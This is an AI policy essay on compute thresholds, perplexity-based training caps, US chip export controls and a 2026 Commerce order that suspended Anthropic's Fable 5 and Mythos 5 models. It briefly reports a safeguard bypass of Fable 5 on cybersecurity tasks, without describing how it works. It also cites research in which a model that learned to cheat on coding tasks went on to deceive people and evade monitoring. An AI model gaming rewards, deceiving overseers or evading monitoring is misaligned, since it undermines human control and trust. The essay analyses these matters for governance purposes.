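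The window that Goodman and colleagues used for supercomputers gives a rough idea of how long a compute threshold can stay useful. Let *L* be the compute behind the best models that anyone can already download, and *U* the least compute that yields the capability regulators fear. A threshold is useful only between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that *L* starts at 10^24 and *U* at 10^26. If *L* grows fourfold and *U* halves each year, the gap shrinks eightfold a year and closes in about 2.2 years. If *U* instead falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the gap closes in about 15 months.

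### A filter, not a verdict

Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an "initial filter" that brings a model to a regulator's attention, after which evaluations and risk assessments determine what the developer must do. They would also allow precautionary measures for models above the threshold, provided that regulators could lift them later. Better proxies for risk exist, such as tested capability, but regulators can't measure them early or cheaply. Ansari criticises the thresholds for ignoring inference but keeps them as a first screen. Epoch AI and the DeepMind paper expect frontier capabilities to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

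This is a good defence for the first appearance of a new ability, which is when a government most needs a warning. It is weaker afterwards, because the filter misses a small company that reproduces the ability a year later with a tenth of the compute. Used this way, the rule's main problem is what it misses. It does little harm to a firm it wrongly catches, which has to file reports and run tests.

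Hard caps are riskier than thresholds used only as filters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would forbid training above some level. Four of them name a limit, and these range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A filter can still be useful despite a thousandfold disagreement about where the danger starts, but a ban set at the wrong end of that range would either stop a great deal of harmless research or permit the models it was meant to prevent.

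### Moving lines, capability tests and regulated companies

Lawmakers could keep the compute trigger useful by lowering the threshold every year to match efficiency gains, but they would have to know the rate. Epoch AI's range implies dividing the threshold by somewhere between 8 and 125,000 over three years. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the larger divisor gives 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which by Heim and Koessler's figures is about a month of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Nobody should take that extrapolation literally, but it shows that no one could responsibly put a fixed rate into a statute.

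Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the frontier and cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. This keeps the number of regulated firms small as budgets rise. But the threshold rises while the compute needed to reach a given level of danger falls, so an open-weight model that matched last year's best with a twentieth of the compute would be exempt. The formula also doesn't account for the abilities of agents, which come largely from what developers and users add after training.

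A capability trigger would apply when testers find that a model can do something dangerous, whatever it cost to train. It is the trigger least affected by cheaper training, because it covers a small distilled model as readily as a huge one. Agents are harder to test, because testers would have to give the model the tools and inference budget that its users will have, and these keep improving after the test. With open-weight models, testers would also have to examine what the model can do after fine-tuning, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. The results arrive after training, so officials can't use them to decide which runs to watch. Someone still has to choose which of the many thousands of models to test, and compute is one of the few quick ways to do that.

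Writing for the think tank Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, using a spending threshold like the one mentioned earlier. This handles agents better than any trigger based on a single model, because a company's duties can cover what it does with agents internally, how it protects its weights and how it supervises reinforcement learning, and nobody has to decide which operations count as training. California's SB 53 goes part of the way by placing its heaviest duties on developers that exceed 10^26 FLOP and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

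Falling training costs are the weak point of a trigger based on company spending. If costs fall tenfold each year, a $100 million training run will cost $100,000 three years later, even if chips get no cheaper. A group could then do the equivalent training while spending far less than a billion-dollar threshold. Regulating the company reaches an open-weight developer before it publishes the weights, but not the people who modify them afterwards. The company trigger is still likely to stay useful longer than the compute filter, mainly because it doesn't depend on how developers get their results.

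### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the result of training in place of its size. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal figures and proposed perplexity as a metric that developers could compare and build safety standards on. Perplexity restates the pretraining loss. For a test text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}},$$

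where *p_i* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (the same thing as loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7. On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

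Perplexity avoids one problem with measuring compute. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, the compute count falls but the model's perplexity does not. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, who for this reason called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

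A limit on pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, however. The same blog notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, by the Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026), uses figures from Anthropic in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against about 0.902, but a capability score of only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

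Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was lead author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw serious drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Lorica describes two. Developers under a cap would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. The first worry is more serious, because a cap that pushed effort toward reinforcement learning could increase the risk it was meant to contain. In research that Anthropic published in 2025, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went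 on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other settings.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on the size of training runs. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the overall open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). So a cap might halve the speed of progress at best. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models, and developers under a real cap would surely put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

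Comparing companies by loss per token is difficult because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models each have a loss of 1.2 per word, but one uses 1.3 tokens per word and the other 1.6, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75, and the second looks much closer to any limit on loss per token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared test text, and measuring loss per character would help too.

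Larsen and colleagues worry more about gaming. A developer could build a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, which would make its measured perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also expect unused discoveries to pile up while a cap holds, allowing a sudden jump in capability if someone breaks the agreement or steals them. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay has value and an imperfect standard gives developers something to amend. That seems right if the cap is short and comes with limits on later stages of training. It is much less clear for a cap that lasts for years, since developers would have time to make up the difference with reinforcement learning.

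Open-weight models are the easiest to check because anyone who downloads one can calculate its perplexity, as Ivanov's comparison shows. But an agreement among leading companies would not bind a developer that hadn't joined it, and perplexity doesn't measure the tools and permissions that turn a model into an agent. Lorica would rather track how much of the work of building new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Those quantities are closer to what Pachocki and Kaplan fear, but neither has an agreed unit, so a legislature could not yet use them as a trigger.

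## Export controls on AI chips

Compute thresholds and perplexity limits depend on developers measuring their own training and answering to the authority that set the limit. Companies in a rival country do neither, so since October 2022 the United States has tried to restrict the hardware they can get.

### A threat model built around shipments

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had also run the supercomputer limits, began to require licences for exporting the fastest AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The concern was that a rival state would buy chips in bulk, ship them home and train frontier models on them for its armed forces and intelligence services. Officials could prevent this by refusing the exporter a licence.

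Much of that was sound. American companies such as Nvidia design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*), so there was a chokepoint. Training a leading model took thousands of chips working together, so a country short of chips would struggle to train one. But the controls also rested on the assumptions that whoever uses a chip's computing power must possess the chip, and that training is the stage at which a rival gains something dangerous.

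The first assumption was already out of date in 2022. BIS had decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on one.

### Total processing performance

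BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. For a chip that performs *R* trillion operations per second on numbers *b* bits long,

$$\mathrm{TPP} = R \times b.$$

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is now the usual yardstick for AI hardware, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP rating of about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is about the same at either precision. The 2022 threshold was 4,800, just low enough to cover Nvidia's older A100, which is rated 4,992. Like MTOPS, TPP is a theoretical peak that leaves out how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory.

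At first the rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with each other at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept selling to China by making the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. According to the National Law Review, the new measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, a tactic they had used to get around the supercomputer limits. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, just under the next threshold of 2,400.

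| Date | What changed | Problem it addressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences for fast chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | China buying American chips |
| October 2023 | Performance density replaces the link test | Chips designed to fall just below the line |
| December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | China building its own chips |
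| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets limits for most of the world | Chips reaching China through other countries |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Protests from industry and allies |
| September 2025 | Controls extend to affiliates of blacklisted firms; BIS suspends this in November for a year | Purchases through subsidiaries |
| January 2026 | BIS will consider licences for China for chips such as Nvidia's H200 | Lost sales and influence |
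| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Renting chips abroad |

The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) describes its three tiers, in which close allies could buy chips almost freely, a large middle group faced strict caps, and countries such as China could buy none. TechSpot reports that the rule would also have treated leasing restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers as a violation. The Trump administration dropped the rule after objections that mostly concerned the caps on friendly countries. This also removed the leasing provision, which BIS did not replace for eighteen months.

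### Rented chips and smuggled ones

In the meantime, Chinese companies used the cloud to access Nvidia chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists several cases. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech trained AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 Blackwells. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

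In May 2026 BIS confirmed that any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence to receive these chips anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy a single H100 without permission, but it could legally rent a thousand from another company in Malaysia.

Nobody knows how much computing power China was renting from cloud companies. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that the likely amount was around 670,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips), with an upper bound of 9 million. The likely figure is based on press reports of known deals, and the upper bound covers nearly everything that cloud companies had available to rent. Even the likely figure would raise China's total computing power by more than 60%. King also estimated that Chinese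 companies would own less than 5% as much computing power as American ones in 2026, so the controls on shipments were working fairly well, but cloud rentals offset part of their effect.

Smuggling is less of a problem for the threat model than renting is, because the rule already forbids smuggling and the failure is in enforcement. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business and, according to Tom's Hardware, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it passed restricted chips to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department delayed for months before adding the company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026.

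According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is roughly a million H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. King's percentages imply that Chinese companies own only about that many in total, so either much of China's stock arrived illegally or one of the estimates is far off.

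### Training with fewer chips

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. V3 came close to the best American models of the time. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at less than $6 million. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

That conclusion was too strong. Nvidia had designed the H800 to pass the 2022 link test, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence about a badly chosen metric than about controls in general. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said earlier that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Harithas judged that DeepSeek "may have tilted the board" but that China still lacked the computing power to run models at scale.

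Efficient training weakens the controls less if officials fear losing an AI race, because the side with more chips can use the same methods. If they fear that a rival will acquire a particular ability, such as help with designing a weapon, efficient training gradually makes the controls ineffective, and withholding chips only delays the rival.

### Agents and memory

An agent that works on a task for hours reads and writes far more text than a chatbot answering a question. The number of agents a country can run depends on its inference compute, so chips matter after training as well as during it. Agents therefore strengthen the general case for chip controls, but they make TPP a worse measure for deciding which chips to control.

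A chip has to read the model's weights and the stored conversation from memory to generate each new token, and memory speed often limits how fast it can do this. The H20 had only about a seventh of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster, and it could run some large language models at least as quickly. A rule based on TPP alone therefore classed a good inference chip as a weak one. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to allow sales again. When BIS opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, its rule capped both memory speed (6,500 gigabytes per second) and TPP (21,000).

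### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the press release, which is unusual for a BIS rule. An exporter or data-centre owner can work through its main provision in this order:

1. Is the data centre going to serve a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo? CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The location of the data centre doesn't matter, as long as it is outside the United States.
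2. Will it give such customers more than 12,000,000 TPP in total? Linked data centres count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that a network joins so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
3. Does the exporter know this at the time of the sale? If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence.
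4. Is the customer only running a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products in an online shop? If so, the rule does not apply.

Anyone still covered must apply for a licence, and BIS decides case by case. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence "or face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. American companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule gives Chinese chip designers fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for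 model weights.

BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without fully overturning it, because the rule still controls the chip, based on what its owner will do with it. A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so American data centres fall outside the provision. Tan warned in May that restricting access only through foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards American clouds. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would cover both foreign and American data centres by defining remote access as an export.

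### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 is rated at 15,800 TPP, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. A Blackwell chip is rated at roughly 36,000 TPP, so about 330 would reach it. INF Tech's cluster was about seven times the threshold and Tencent's about 45 times.

A cluster exactly at the line performs 12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the peak. Assuming 40%, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take

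$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 7.5 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 386 days. California's 10^26 would take more than ten years. A company that stayed below the line could therefore not train anything near the current frontier.

A cluster of 760 H100s could still train useful models. Developers now do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic. TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, but compute thresholds count it as a whole operation, so the cluster could reach 10^25 operations in about 193 days. DeepSeek's figures allow an estimate that doesn't require guessing utilization. Its final V3 run took 2.8 million chip-hours, so the cluster could repeat it in about five months.

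The same cluster, which needs a year to train one mid-sized model, could run thousands of agents around the clock from the first day. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that its public service, running on an average of about 1,800 H800s, had produced 168 billion tokens in a day. At that rate, 760 chips would produce about 70 billion. An agent that writes 20 tokens per second continuously produces 1.7 million a day, so the cluster could run about 40,000 of them. Agents reread long histories as they work, which chat mostly doesn't require, so a more cautious estimate would be 10,000. A larger model would lower it further.

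BIS was aware of this, since the rule mentions computing power used for "training or running" advanced models, but it uses one number for both, and that number suits training much better. The provision on linked data centres has the same weakness. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so splitting a run between two sites would probably link them. Agents can work separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres and, as the rule is written, none of the ten would exceed the threshold.

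The recommender exemption creates another way around the controls. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommendation systems and also builds language models, and Tan reports that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

Companies outside China can run Chinese open-weight models without selling or renting chips to a Chinese customer. Feldgoise and colleagues found that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Any of them can run it on American chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond to the rule by training at home and running their models overseas.

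It is also unclear where 12,000,000 came from. The Diffusion Rule had a licence exemption for small quantities, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* puts at 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The two figures measure different things, since the older one covered purchases by buyers outside China. But two administrations set these thresholds for a significant amount less than two years apart, and the older one is more than twice the newer.

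### Do controls preserve a lead or create a rival?

Supporters of the controls point to China's lag in hardware. Feldgoise and colleagues write that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export, and King's figure of less than 5% supports this. Opponents, among them Jensen Huang of Nvidia, argue that restrictions push China to build its own industry, which will leave the United States without sales or leverage. Tan adds that China can retaliate. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths after Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

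The first of the two claims in the self-reliance argument is that controls make Beijing want its own chips. That was true to a degree, but Beijing set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and it has not eased its push when Washington has eased the controls. After the January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The cloud vendor Spheron reports that none had shipped by the middle of the year, because Beijing had told companies to pause their orders and customs officials were refusing the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) likewise found no sign that American policy was changing China's push to make its own chips.

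The other claim, that controls give Chinese chipmakers customers, is stronger. Companies such as Alibaba would probably have kept buying Nvidia chips if they could, and the controls pushed their money and engineers to domestic suppliers such as Huawei. But extra demand does little to increase output in the short run as long as Chinese factories can sell every chip they make. Output should grow later, as the revenue pays for new factories and better designs.

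Rhodium Group's scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. In one scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and channels Chinese demand through American cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces the remote access rule, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

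| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

These figures allow a rough test of the self-reliance argument. If its supporters are right that China's production would grow slowly under the transactional policy but quickly under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would give the larger lead in 2027. On Rhodium's numbers, then, self-reliance is not a good reason to relax the controls before 2030. It may become one afterwards, because a China with its own large chip industry would be much less exposed to American pressure than one that still bought from Nvidia, but the scenarios end too early to settle this.

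Rhodium thinks the central disagreement is about AI that builds better AI. The 2027 column matters most if that process soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, while the 2030 column and the years after it matter more if the effects arrive gradually. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

A country's lead in AI capability grows less than proportionally with its lead in compute. By the earlier efficiency formula, a country with *F* times less compute can match today's best model after *h* log₂ *F*, so doubling the American lead adds one halving time (*h*), or roughly four to eight months on the estimates by Epoch AI and *The Price of Progress*. A sixfold lead in compute would mean a lead of 9 to 20 months. The Singapore document estimates a lag of 3 to 12 months for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Chinese developers may be closer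 than their hardware suggests because they can distil American models, rent American chips and concentrate their own on a few projects. Doubling the lead matters more directly for inference, where compute limits how many agents a country can run at once.

### A gap that took four years to close

The 2022 controls were probably never a liability in the sense used here. They prevented a good deal, since Chinese companies own only a small fraction of the compute that American ones do. The harm from lost sales and Chinese retaliation was hardly larger than this benefit, and the controls did not block better protection, because the remote access rule builds on them. They did have a gap, and after the rule came out, the chairman of the House committee on China said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

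## Export controls applied to models themselves

A chip has to be shipped to where it will be installed, but most people who use a leading AI model never receive the model file. They send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its answers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to control this kind of use, and one of the most capable AI models on sale went offline worldwide for 18 days.

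### Exports that never leave the country

The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover knowledge and software as well as goods. The bureau's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States. A company can also export without sending anything abroad. If it reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the bureau counts this as an export to the country the foreigner comes from, known as a deemed export. An American company that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office may need the same licence as it would to send the design to India. The bureau's guidance on *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees.

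*15 C.F.R. § 734.15* defines "release" narrowly. It happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program that a computer runs. The engineer in Texas can therefore use a controlled program without causing a deemed export, as long as nobody reveals the source code.

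The export regulations do not cover published material. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example through an open library or a subscription that anyone may buy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion to the constitutional protection of free access to information. The exclusion also has a practical basis, because a licence requirement does little to control something foreigners can already download, as the government learned from encryption in the 1990s.

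BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can also tell one company, in a private "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment, and that BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

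### A control on weights that never applied

The Biden administration added model weights to the export control list in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The law firm King & Spalding describes the entry as a worldwide licence requirement for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement also covered weights that companies produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

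The entry was written for the risk that a rival would obtain the weights of a leading American model, by theft or transfer, and run it without the developer's safeguards. That fear was reasonable, and the weights of a closed model are a chokepoint because only the developer has them. But the entry did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, an omission that *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises. It also did not cover foreigners' use of a model on the developer's servers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the debate over weights had largely left out the text and code that models produce for their users.

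Companies never had to comply with the new classification. GAO gives the compliance date as 15 May 2025, and BIS abandoned the rule that same month. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it as part of the remote access rule, according to Morrison Foerster. So when officials wanted to control a particular model in June 2026, the only classification written for models was one BIS had already abandoned.

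### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to an official who spoke to Axios, the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release but did not succeed.

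At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", or face criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) notes that Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction and set no end date. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. Its older models stayed available.

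David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic denied that the finding was serious. It said that the flaws the model had found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through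 a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick judged that suitable safeguards were in place and noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained blocked until 30 June, when the department lifted all the controls. Customers regained access the next day.

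Anthropic had made several concessions by then, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The new classifier blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests than the old one did.

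Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute required approval to sell an AI model to Americans, but Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so in effect it needed an export licence to sell at home.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

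The order was lawful only if Anthropic exported something when a foreigner used its models. That export could be the weights, the model's answers, or access to the running model.

Commerce has the strongest claim over weights, since they are the technology itself. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected only the foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein observes that this might have shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

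Export controls could plausibly apply to a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some software for cyberattacks. An answer that gave a foreign user the means to build such software could count as technology, and the user would have received it. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build. The letter also covered answers that the models had not yet generated, although BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release.

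That leaves access, which is what the order restricted. A user who types a question into Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, source code or a description of its design. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, just as BIS did not count renting out computing power as an export. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives thought it needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to change this. If access were already an export, the bill would have little purpose.

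A Harvard Law Review article predicts that Commerce will reply that access allows distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of using on its models. The article answers that the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy seems right as a reading of the current text but is weaker as policy, because distillation can reproduce much of a model's general ability, whereas reverse engineering recovers a single program. This difference is a good reason for Congress to extend the definition to cover access, but it does not show that the definition already does.

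Commerce's choice of regulation was also odd. Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies. On 18 June, two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask what evidence he had of a military-intelligence use, and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

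Other laws would not have helped much. The president's emergency economic powers cover some cloud services, and the Treasury has used them against Russia. But Congress has barred using them to restrict "informational materials", which may include what a chatbot writes. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

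The legal dispute rests on an outdated picture of how technology spreads. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes export powers as built around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. A hosted model involves no such transfer, and agents fit the picture even less well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might need to check every internal tool and autonomous agent that sends requests to a controlled model. An agent has no nationality, so if an American company's agent queries the model and a French employee reads the result, the old definition of an export gives a lawyer little help in deciding whether the export was the agent's request, the employee's reading or neither.

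### What the order prevented and what it cost

How much the order protected against attacks depends on whether the bypass exposed abilities that attackers could not find elsewhere. Anthropic tested this after the shutdown. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. All of these other models stayed on the market during the shutdown.

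Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which concerns only the flaws in one report. Other evidence suggests the underlying model was stronger than its competitors. Cody describes a British government test in which an AI system tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and an earlier preview version of Mythos did so more often. Officials might reasonably have worried that a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards meant there were larger ones. Anthropic says nobody had found a bypass that unlocked the model's full abilities, and that Commerce's own AI testing centre judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

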